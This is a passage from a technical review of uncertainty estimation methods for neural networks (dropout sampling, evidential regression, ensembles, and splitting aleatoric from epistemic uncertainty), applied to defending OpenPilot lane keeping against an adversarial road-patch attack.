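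The variance from a limited number of passes is itself uncertain. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat\sigma^2)}{\sigma^2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{T-1}} ,$$

which is 32% for $T = 20$. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so its relative error is about half as large, or 16%. A true standard deviation of 0.10 metres will typically come out somewhere between 0.08 and 0.12. With 10 passes, the error of the standard deviation is 24%, and with 100 it is 7%. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate.

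Dividing by $T$ rather than $T-1$ also makes the variance too small on average, by 5% at $T = 20$ and by 20% at $T = 5$. The random error can be larger than the formula gives, because dropout outputs need not be normally distributed. If occasional extreme values raise the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, from 3 to 6, the relative error of the variance at $T = 20$ rises from 32% to 51%.

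Sampling noise in the variance estimate can look like the effect of an attack. Suppose the true variance of a lane point is the same in two frames, and a system estimates it with 20 fresh passes on each. In one comparison out of twenty, the second estimate will be more than 2.17 times the first. Averaging over neighbouring lane points reduces this noise less than their number suggests, because each pass switches off the same units for all of them. Using the same 20 random choices of units for every frame would remove some of the noise from the comparison.

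### Evidential regression

Even 20 passes may be too many for a car. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, get both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass. They treat the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of the true position as unknown and have the network predict a distribution over both:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma,\ \sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta) .$$

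The second distribution is an inverse gamma, a common choice for an unknown variance. The network has four outputs for each lane point, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The predicted position is $\gamma$, and the two variances are

$$\sigma_{\text{data}}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{model}}^2 = \operatorname{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

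One can read $\nu$ as the number of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean. With $\nu = 4$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.02$ m², the data variance is 0.01 m², and the model variance is a quarter of that.

Averaging over all values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student's t-distribution for the true position, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \operatorname{St}_{2\alpha}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha) .$$

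The first term fits the t-distribution to the data. The second penalizes high evidence, $2\nu+\alpha$, where the network's prediction is wrong. The designer has to choose $\lambda$. Too small a value makes the network overconfident, and too large a value inflates the uncertainty.

Amini and colleagues tested the method on estimating depth in indoor photographs. Its stated confidence levels differed from the share of intervals that contained the true depth by an average of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On a small housing data set, the method took 0.85 milliseconds per prediction, while the ensemble and dropout took more than 3 milliseconds with five parallel passes.

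### Do evidential outputs measure model uncertainty?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows that the data do not determine how the method divides the uncertainty. The t-distribution in the loss depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so different pairs that give this expression the same value fit equally well. The rows below all have $\alpha = 3$ and produce the same t-distribution.

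| $\nu$ | $\beta$ (m²) | Data variance (m²) | Model variance (m²) | Sum (m²) | Evidence $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 3.5 |

The model variance in the last row is four times that in the first, but both rows fit every training frame equally well. Only the penalty differs between them, and it decreases with less evidence whenever the error is nonzero. Minimising the penalty as far as possible drives $\nu$ toward zero regardless of the data.

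In practice, training stops before that happens. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on a noisy cubic curve and found that $\nu$ mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of it. Large errors early in training push $\nu$ down, and it stays low. The model variance therefore depends on the speed of learning, which often happens to be slow where data are scarce. The data uncertainty was also wrong. It peaked at about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. Meinert and colleagues call the method a heuristic and say that only relative changes in its model uncertainty are meaningful.

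The sum in the table stays the same despite the ambiguity, but a system that uses only this total still cannot rely on it to rise on an attacked image. Like an ordinary variance output, the sum is the variance of a distribution fitted to the training errors.

Other critics reach similar conclusions about evidential methods in general. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues find the same kind of ambiguity in a wider set of methods, including classifiers (*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, 2024). Shen, Ryu and colleagues report that the learned model uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data, which contradicts its definition (*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, 2024). Davies, Cerutti and colleagues suspect that the penalty used for classifiers links data uncertainty to model uncertainty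 (*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, 2023).

The best defence of the method is that its uncertainty estimates are often useful anyway. Meinert and colleagues themselves confirm that the model uncertainty was large outside the range of the training data. Others have tried to repair the training. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a term to the loss because networks otherwise stop learning from examples with very high uncertainty. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the loss for classifiers from variational inference and limits how much evidence a network can output. Neither repair removes the ambiguity between $\nu$ and $\beta$. Shen and colleagues suggest adding a separate estimate of model uncertainty, but the extra computation removes much of the method's appeal.

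### Recent comparisons on images

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) compares several of these methods on labelling every pixel in street scenes from Cityscapes and indoor scenes from NYUv2. In the table, "overlap" measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones, and "errors flagged" is the share of wrongly labelled pixels whose uncertainty is above the image's median.

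| Method | Cityscapes overlap | Cityscapes errors flagged | Cityscapes time per image | NYUv2 overlap | NYUv2 errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 76.2% | 59 ms | 43.6% | 81.3% |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 76.1% | 80.2% | 656 ms | 38.2% | 77.3% |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 copies | 74.4% | 91.7% | 315 ms | 39.1% | 80.0% |
| Evidential classifier | 70.8% | 51.1% | 73 ms | 37.9% | 74.5% |

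A random score would flag about 50% of the errors, since half of all pixels lie above the median. The evidential classifier barely beat that on street scenes. The sub-ensemble did best there and in artificial fog, where it flagged 89.5% of the errors, against 80.1% for the single network. Dropout limited the system to about 1.5 images per second, and in artificial rain it flagged 78.3% of the errors, against 80.9% for the single network. No method beat the single network on the indoor scenes.

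All these scores use predictive entropy, which mixes data and model uncertainty, so they do not show which method estimates model uncertainty best. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly with images that many people had labelled. The labels show how ambiguous each image is, so the researchers could calculate how much of a network's expected error a perfect predictor would have avoided. They call this part the regret, and a good estimate of model uncertainty should be high where the regret is high.

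One study ranked fourteen methods by how well they identified regret, the avoidable part of a model's error, and again by how well they detected images from other data sets. On CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels per image, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.18 when the other data sets were similar to CIFAR-10H and 0.04 when they were very different. The correlations were higher on a set of faces labelled by age, at 0.64 and 0.47 respectively. A method that detects unfamiliar images well can therefore estimate the avoidable error poorly.

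The table below compares the methods by what they require for a regression task such as lane keeping. Passes are per image, after training.

| Method | Passes | Retraining needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | one per stored sample, often hundreds | yes, at extreme cost | impractical for large networks |
| Variational inference | $T$ | yes, with about twice as many values to train | usually covers one peak of the posterior |
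| Dropout in training and inference | $T$, often 10 or more | only if the network was trained without dropout | variance depends on dropout rate and architecture |
| Dropout at inference only | $T$, often 10 or more | no | reduced networks never fitted to the data |
| Deep ensemble | one per network, usually 5 | yes, several full trainings | cost, and blind to errors all members share |
| Sub-ensemble | one through the shared part, one per copy of the last part | yes, for the copied part | no disagreement from the shared part |
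| Evidential regression | 1 | yes, with a new loss and four outputs | data do not determine the split into two variances |

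## Combining the two estimates and checking that they are separate

In each pass, a lane-keeping network with dropout and a variance output returns a position $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ for each lane point. After $T$ passes, the designer needs to combine the $T$ positions and $T$ variances into a single standard deviation. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato et al., 2017) gives one rule for this based on the law of total variance and another based on entropy. The first suits lane positions, and the second also works for class labels.

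### The rule for lane positions

Suppose the true position $y$ arises in two steps. First, draw a set of weights $\omega$ from the posterior. Then draw $y$ from the distribution that the network with these weights predicts, which has mean $\mu_\omega$ and variance $\sigma_\omega^2$. For fixed weights, the average of $y^2$ is $\sigma_\omega^2 + \mu_\omega^2$. Averaging over the weights as well, and subtracting the square of the overall mean, gives

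$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_\omega^2 + \mu_\omega^2\big] - \mathbb{E}[\mu_\omega]^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_\omega^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}(\mu_\omega) .$$

The total variance is therefore the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The first term is the data variance, and the second is the model variance. With $T$ passes, the estimate is

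$$\hat\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The derivation does not require the distributions to be normal or the means and variances to be independent. Only variances add up in this way, so the square root comes after the sum.

The table applies the rule to an invented lane point whose true position is 1.80 metres. For simplicity, all five passes predict the same data variance.

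| | Ordinary image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positions (m) | 1.78, 1.82, 1.80, 1.79, 1.81 | 2.10, 2.50, 2.30, 1.90, 2.70 |
| Average position (m) | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ (m) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Data variance (m²) | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| Model variance (m²) | 0.0002 | 0.0800 |
| Total variance (m²) | 0.0027 | 0.1200 |
| $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ (m) | 0.052 | 0.346 |
| Attack-induced error (m) | – | 0.50 |

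The attack raises the total standard deviation almost sevenfold, which would be hard to miss. But the one-standard-deviation interval, from 1.95 to 2.65 metres, does not contain the true position. Scatter between passes accounts for two thirds of the total variance on the attacked image, compared with 7% on the ordinary one. If the patch had moved all five predictions to about 2.30 metres, the error would have been the same, but there would have been almost no model variance.

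Jiao and colleagues use the simpler sum $\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{data}}^2$, with one data variance instead of an average. This is a fair substitute if all passes predict about the same variance. Suppose instead that four passes on the attacked image predict a standard deviation of 0.10 metres and the fifth predicts 0.40. The average variance is still 0.04 m², so the full rule gives 0.346 metres. The simpler sum gives 0.30 metres with the variance from one of the first four passes and 0.49 metres with the variance from the fifth.

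With dropout, every pass returns a variance, so averaging them takes almost no extra computation. The shortcut saves work mainly when a separate network supplies the data variance. A designer might also take the data variance from one extra pass with all units on, but that value may be too small. If the network outputs $s = \log\sigma^2$ and the extra pass gives roughly the average $s$, then $e^{s}$ from that pass is smaller than the average variance whenever $s$ varies between passes. For normally distributed $s$ with a standard deviation of 1, the average variance is 1.65 times the value from the extra pass.

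### The rule for class labels

For a classifier, the designer first averages the probabilities from all passes, $\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$. The entropy of a set of probabilities is $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, and the rule is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_y p_t(y)\log\frac{p_t(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

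Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference verifies this. The $\log p_t$ part gives minus the average entropy, which cancels the first term, and the $\log \bar p$ part gives the predictive entropy. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one pass from the average. It is never negative, so the mutual information is zero only if all passes agree.

Suppose two networks classify a sign as either a stop sign or a speed limit sign. If both give 50/50, the average is also 50/50, with an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each network has the same entropy as the average, so the mutual information is 0 and all the uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. If one network gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is still 50/50 and the predictive entropy is still 0.69 nats. But each network has an entropy of only 0.06 nats, which leaves 0.64 nats of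 mutual information.

The total is the same in both cases, so only the split distinguishes a sign for which both networks' predictions are uncertain from one for which their predictions conflict. Smith and Gal relate this split to the rule for regression by showing that the variance of the class probabilities across passes is the leading term in an expansion of the mutual information. Summed over both classes, this variance is 0 in the first case and 0.48 in the second. Smith and Gal preferred mutual information for detecting attacks, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, dispute their evidence and report that detection fails even when the attack targets only accuracy.

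### Objections to the entropy split

Mutual information is nearly at its maximum when two networks make confident, opposite predictions. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that this is not the state of greatest ignorance. If a classifier has no knowledge, every probability of a stop sign between 0 and 1 should be equally plausible. The predictive entropy is then 1 bit (0.69 nats), but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as data uncertainty. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than lack of knowledge. This is a more serious problem for deciding where more training data would help than for detecting attacks, where a measure of conflict may be enough.

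They also find that mutual information depends on where the predictions lie. It is 0.04 bits when the plausible probabilities are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70, but 0.08 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, although both ranges are equally wide. The variance of the lane positions does not have this fault, because moving all predictions by half a metre leaves it unchanged. In response to such criticism, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measuring uncertainty separately for each label.

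Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before training, both the total uncertainty and the model uncertainty should be at their maximum. Predictive entropy, which measures the total, and mutual information, which measures the model part, have the same maximum, so data uncertainty would have to be zero for the sum to hold, however ambiguous the signs are. This argument does not apply directly to lane positions, because a variance in square metres has no fixed maximum. A related problem does apply, because the data part is an average over the predictions of networks with limited knowledge. It therefore changes as they learn, and it can be higher or lower than the true data uncertainty.

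Their experiments support this. They trained classifiers of digits and small photographs on 1% to 100% of the available images, using ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around one set of trained weights. More data should not lower the data uncertainty, but in three of four cases its estimate started high and fell as the number of images grew. When they instead shrank the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels, the estimate of model uncertainty mostly stayed very low even though accuracy fell sharply.

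Which part of the uncertainty rises can also depend on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. Both parts rose with the ensemble, but almost only the model part rose with the Laplace approximation. They judge that the total uncertainty behaves "fairly sensibly" but that its split into two parts often looks implausible.

### How far the two parts move together

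If the two estimates measure different things, they should not always rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between average entropy and mutual information ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

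Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so networks know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the estimates of an ordinary network and those of the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis estimate was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, as a measure of model uncertainty should be. However, they had tuned the method to detect images distorted at one severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level.

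De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that a high correlation between the two estimates does not prove that they fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If ambiguous images really are the less familiar ones, even perfect estimates would be correlated. They therefore change one source of uncertainty at a time, training on between 1% and 100% of the images in one experiment and shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels in the other. They then correlate each estimate with the loss of accuracy, which they use as a stand-in for the added uncertainty.

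Write $\rho_{\text{own}}$ for an estimate's correlation with the source it should follow and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ for its correlation with the other source. Their score averages four deviations from the ideal:

$$\text{UDE} = \frac{1}{4}\Big(|\rho_{\text{own}}^{\text{data}} - 1| + |\rho_{\text{own}}^{\text{model}} - 1| + |\rho_{\text{other}}^{\text{data}}| + |\rho_{\text{other}}^{\text{model}}|\Big).$$

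Perfect separation gives a score of 0. If both estimates were simply the total uncertainty, and that total followed the loss of accuracy perfectly, the score would be 0.5, because each estimate would respond fully to both sources. The table shows averages over four data sets. De Jong and colleagues tested the entropy rule and a version that applies the regression rule to the logits, then converts each part to an entropy. DropConnect switches off weights instead of units, and Flipout is a form of variational inference.

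| Method | UDE, entropy rule | UDE, regression rule on logits |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |

Compared with 0.5, the entropy rule separates the two parts only slightly, and the logit version does worse than no separation. De Jong and colleagues got better results with an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its model part had a correlation of 0.97 with its own source and 0.02 with the other. Its data part correlated almost perfectly with its own source, but its correlation with the other was 0.95. When they instead adapted pretrained networks to CIFAR-10, the two parts were almost indistinguishable. This result may be more relevant to a car, because many perception networks start from pretrained weights.

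However, a correlation does not show how large a change is. An estimate that changes by 1% in step with accuracy has the same correlation as one that triples, so the score can exaggerate small leaks.

All these tests concern classification, and there is much less evidence for regression. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) fitted networks to 1,000 points from a wave whose noise grew from left to right. Dropout overestimated the model uncertainty within the training range. Beyond that range, ensembles and Flipout predicted a constant data variance, although the noise would have kept growing. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori judged ensembles the best overall at separating model uncertainty from data uncertainty, but the curve is much simpler than camera images.

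### Two words for several quantities

A deeper criticism is that nobody has clearly defined what the two parts should measure. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find that researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four quantities, which can coincide but generally differ: the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average entropy of the current networks, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data.

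For the two contradicting networks, the average entropy of 0.06 nats suggests that more data would remove almost all the uncertainty. But if the sign is so faded that both labels are equally likely, 0.69 nats would remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat average entropy and mutual information as estimates that can be far off because they are made from limited data. They show large errors even in simple models where they could calculate the posterior exactly. On this view, the correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues measured result from inaccurate estimates.

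They propose defining uncertainty through the decision instead, as the loss that a system expects, by its own beliefs, when it takes the action it considers best. If the loss is the squared error of a position, this expected loss is exactly the total variance. If it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, the expected loss is the predictive entropy. The reducible part is the expected drop in this loss after more training, and it depends on which data someone collects. A thousand frames of hairpins would reduce it by a different amount than a thousand frames of motorway.

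One argument for the split is that it has worked in practice. Depeweg and colleagues had a network choose which data to learn from in a simulated system that abruptly returns an agent to the start when it crosses one edge. The model part of the uncertainty was highest near that edge, where the behaviour is hardest to learn, but the total uncertainty was not. Choosing data by the model part gave a test log-likelihood of 1.18, against 0.57 for choosing by the total. In another of their tests, with two-peaked noise, the two criteria did about equally well.

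Bickford Smith and colleagues found that selecting training data by mutual information often works better than selecting it by predictive entropy, even where mutual information is the worse estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. Their explanation is that mutual information approximates how much the next few examples would reveal about the weights. This supports using the model part to choose training data, but it does not show that the model part measures how wrong an output is.

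*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) answers the criticism with a third term, splitting one risk into bias, variance and a generalized entropy. For a squared error, this resembles the familiar decomposition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu_t)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[y]-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_t)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(y)}_{\text{noise}} .$$

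For the attacked lane point, the bias term is $0.50^2 = 0.25$ m², about three times the model variance. The two estimated variances correspond to the other two terms. Calculating the bias requires the true position.

### Using only the total, or each part

Most of the dispute about how to split the uncertainty matters little to a system that uses only the total. If both parts come from the same passes, the law of total variance fixes their sum, whatever the parts are called. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) similarly point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of a system's uncertainty may be irrelevant when it has to act. A planner that keeps the car a safe distance from the edge of the interval needs only the interval's width. However, Jiao and colleagues use the data part alone in one step, to weight the lane points when fitting a curve.

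Even the total has problems, including the missing bias term. A total calculated from the network's own beliefs also does not guarantee accuracy, which is why Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on comparison with outside data.

The third is double counting, because each learned variance already includes that network's own error. Suppose two networks predict 1.70 and 1.90 metres for the earlier glare frames, where the line's position has a mean of 1.80 metres and a variance of 0.01 m². Each network learns a variance of 0.02 m², and the rule adds 0.01 m² for their disagreement, which gives a total of 0.03 m². But the average of their predictions equals the line's mean position, so the expected squared error is 0.01 m² and the interval is 73% too wide.

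Correlations and leaks between the two parts directly affect a system that uses each part separately. De Jong and colleagues contrast an object that the camera cannot see properly, where a new picture would help, with one that is clearly visible but unfamiliar, where a person could help. For lane keeping, high data uncertainty might be a reason to slow down until the view improves, and high model uncertainty a reason to store the frame for training. A system that confuses the two would take the wrong action even if its total were correct. Treating a rise in model uncertainty as a sign of an attack would be equally risky, because the ensemble and the Laplace approximation divided the uncertainty for the polygons so differently.

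### A check with noisy labels and fewer frames

A designer who wants to use the parts separately can adapt the two experiments of de Jong and colleagues. The designer trains one set of networks normally, a second with noisy labels, and a third on fewer frames, then runs all three sets on the same unaltered test frames.

To create the noisy labels, the designer adds a random shift to each recorded lane position and leaves the images unchanged. *From Risk to Uncertainty*, a 2024 study, similarly swapped labels on purpose because standard image collections contain almost no data uncertainty of their own. Blurring or otherwise altering the images could make them unfamiliar as well as ambiguous, which would raise both parts of the uncertainty.

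In regression, the designer can predict how much the data variance should increase. If the normal data variance is 0.0025 m² and the added shift has a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the new data variance should be about $0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125$ m². A much smaller value would mean that the networks had memorized the noise or that the variance output had not learned it.

It is less obvious how the model part should change as label noise increases. De Jong and colleagues expect it to stay roughly constant, whereas Wimmer and colleagues expect it to increase somewhat. A simple average of $n$ measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, supports the second view. Its variance is $\sigma^2/n$, so noisier labels also make the average less certain. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite the same difficulty for linear models, where even a perfect calculation does not separate the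 two kinds of uncertainty.

This affects how to score the check. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the relative change in the model part by the relative change in the data part:

$$R = \frac{\big(\sigma_{\text{model}}^2(\alpha) - \sigma_{\text{model}}^2(0)\big)/\sigma_{\text{model}}^2(0)}{\big(\sigma_{\text{data}}^2(\alpha) - \sigma_{\text{data}}^2(0)\big)/\sigma_{\text{data}}^2(0)} ,$$

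where $\alpha$ is the noise level. The original version uses entropy-based measures for classifiers, and this one replaces them with variances. A value near 0 means that label noise barely affects the model part. For the simple average, both variances rise fivefold, so $R$ is 1 even though nothing is wrong. In regression, it is therefore better to look at the absolute changes too. A model variance that rises from 0.0002 to 0.0010 m² is still small next to a data variance of 0.0125.

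For the second comparison, the designer restores the correct labels and trains on a quarter of the frames, keeping the same mix of roads. De Jong and colleagues make proportionally more passes through a smaller training set so that the networks are not undertrained. The model variance should rise, up to about fourfold if it behaves like $\sigma^2/n$, while the data variance should stay near 0.0025 m². If the data variance falls, the networks have probably memorized the training frames. If it rises, it probably includes errors that more training data would remove.

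With five repetitions of each setting, the check takes 75 training runs for an ensemble of five networks and 15 for dropout. De Jong and colleagues caution that two parts that separate well on average over a data set may still be mixed up on an individual image. This matters for a planner, which has to act on individual frames.

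## Lane centring under a road-patch attack

Jiao and colleagues used the summed variance in a complete driving system, from the camera image to the steering wheel. They chose OpenPilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which owners can add to many ordinary cars. OpenPilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

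### How OpenPilot steered

In the version that Jiao and colleagues describe, a perception network processes each camera image together with a memory of earlier ones, since lane lines change little from frame to frame. For each lane line, the network outputs one confidence score and 192 points, each with a mean and a standard deviation. It also outputs a predicted path, which is its estimate of where the car should go. The software then fits a smooth curve through the points of each line.

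The planner turns these outputs into a desired path by averaging the left line, the right line and the predicted path, with the confidence scores as weights. When the scores for the lane lines are high, the desired path runs close to the middle of the lane. When they are low, for example because the paint has worn off, it follows the predicted path instead. A controller then picks the steering commands using model predictive control, which simulates the car's motion a short way ahead and chooses the commands that minimise an objective function.

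### What the patch does to the car

The road patch comes from Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. They counted an attack as successful if the car strayed far enough to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. For typical American cars and lanes, the required deviation is 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. They measured deviation as the distance between the car's course with the patch and its course without it, which is the effect of the attack-induced error on the car's position.

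In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the patch succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, and the successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. The patch works by causing errors in one frame after another. The steering can turn only so fast, so at 45 miles per hour a single bad frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

Sato and colleagues also tested whether a car's usual safety features would help. They fed a simulated attack into the lane-detection output of a real Toyota Camry, with cardboard boxes standing just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relies on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the researchers never saw the automatic emergency brake engage.

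Filtering the camera image did not help either. Sato and colleagues tried five methods, including JPEG compression and blurring. With settings mild enough not to affect normal driving, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time.

### The confidence score falls first

In *WIP* (2021), a work-in-progress workshop paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues used a simulator to trace the patch's effect through OpenPilot. In one run, the patch began 40 metres along the road. The confidence scores for both lane lines dropped when the car was about 30 metres along, before it reached the patch or began to deviate. Without a patch, or with one that had no effect, the scores stayed almost level.

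The drop is useful as a warning, but in the original planner it also worsens the attack by moving weight from the lane lines to the predicted path. In the frame that Liang and colleagues plot, all three curves lean left, and the predicted path leads into the opposite lane. Suppose the lines put the lane centre 0.30 metres too far left and the predicted path is 1.00 metre too far left. With a weight of 0.8 on the lines, the desired path is off by 0.44 metres. If the weight falls to 0.2, the error grows to 0.86 metres.

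Jiao and colleagues therefore gave the two numbers different jobs. The confidence score decides when the system should respond, and the variance is meant to determine how. They combine the scores of the two lines, $c_L$ and $c_R$, into

$$c = c_L + c_R - c_L c_R ,$$

which would be the probability that at least one line is right if the scores were independent probabilities. Two scores of 0.3 give 0.51. But scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.92, so an attack that lowered the score of only one line might not trigger a response. The system responds when $c$ falls below a threshold, whose value they do not state.

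### From lane points to a desired path

The data variance requires no extra computation, because OpenPilot's network already outputs a standard deviation for each point. For the model variance, Jiao and colleagues added dropout with a rate of 0.2 and ran 20 passes per image. They used dropout only at inference, so its Bayesian justification does not apply. The system still processed about 20 images per second, the rate at which OpenPilot plans.

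Jiao and colleagues then added the two variances for each point. The two were usually of the same order of magnitude, and in a single frame both grew with distance from the car. They also report that the uncertainty was relatively large as the car approached the patch.

The next step moves each lane line inward by one standard deviation. With positions to the left counted as positive, the bounded lines run through the points

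$$b_{L,i} = \mu_{L,i} - \sigma_{L,i}, \qquad b_{R,i} = \mu_{R,i} + \sigma_{R,i} .$$

In a lane 3.60 metres wide, moving each line inward by its standard deviation of 0.10 metres leaves a corridor 3.40 metres wide. The standard deviations grow further ahead, and the corridor's edges meet where both standard deviations reach 1.80 metres. Jiao and colleagues treat this roughly triangular area as safe.

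The curve fit for each bounded line weights every point by $1/\sigma_{\text{data}}$, so a nearby point with a data standard deviation of 0.05 metres has ten times the weight of a distant point with a standard deviation of 0.50 metres.

To combine the two curves $p_L$ and $p_R$, the planner adds up the total standard deviations along each line. Writing $S_L$ and $S_R$ for these sums, the weighted path is

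$$p_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{S_R}{S_L+S_R}\,p_L + \frac{S_L}{S_L+S_R}\,p_R ,$$

so the line with less uncertainty has more influence. The desired path mixes this with the path that the original OpenPilot would have chosen:

$$p_{\text{desired}} = (1-c)\,p_{\text{weighted}} + c\,p_{\text{OpenPilot}} .$$

This reverses OpenPilot's response to low confidence. A drop in $c$ now moves the car toward a path based on the lane lines, not toward the predicted path. If the patch bends the lines less than it bends the predicted path, the reversal is an improvement whatever the variances are.

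### When the variance can correct the path

The formulas make it possible to check how much the variance contributes. Suppose the true lane lines lie at a distance $a$ on either side of the centre, and the patch moves both detected lines to the left by $e$. Suppose also that each line has the same standard deviation along its whole length, $\sigma_L$ on the left and $\sigma_R$ on the right. The weighted path then lies at

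$$\frac{\sigma_R\,(a+e-\sigma_L) + \sigma_L\,(-a+e+\sigma_R)}{\sigma_L+\sigma_R} = e + a\,\frac{\sigma_R-\sigma_L}{\sigma_L+\sigma_R} .$$

The two inward shifts cancel, leaving only the ratio of the standard deviations. The table gives the results for a lane with $a = 1.80$ metres.

| Shift of both lines to the left | $\sigma_L$ | $\sigma_R$ | Weighted path, left of true centre |
|---|---|---|---|
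| 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.50 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.50 m | 0.35 m | 0.20 m | 0.01 m |
| 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.35 m | 0.99 m |
| 0 m | 0.35 m | 0.20 m | −0.49 m |

If the attack raises the uncertainty of both lines equally, the path is still off by 0.50 metres, even when the uncertainty triples. The path returns to the centre only if the left line is about 1.8 times as uncertain as the right one. Reversing that ratio doubles the error. On an unattacked road, an imbalance in uncertainty moves the path half a metre toward the more certain line.

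Real standard deviations grow with distance, but the cancellation still holds if they grow in the same proportion for both lines. Using bounds of two standard deviations would not change the path either. The size of the total uncertainty therefore barely affects this step, although estimating the damage would require an accurate value for it.

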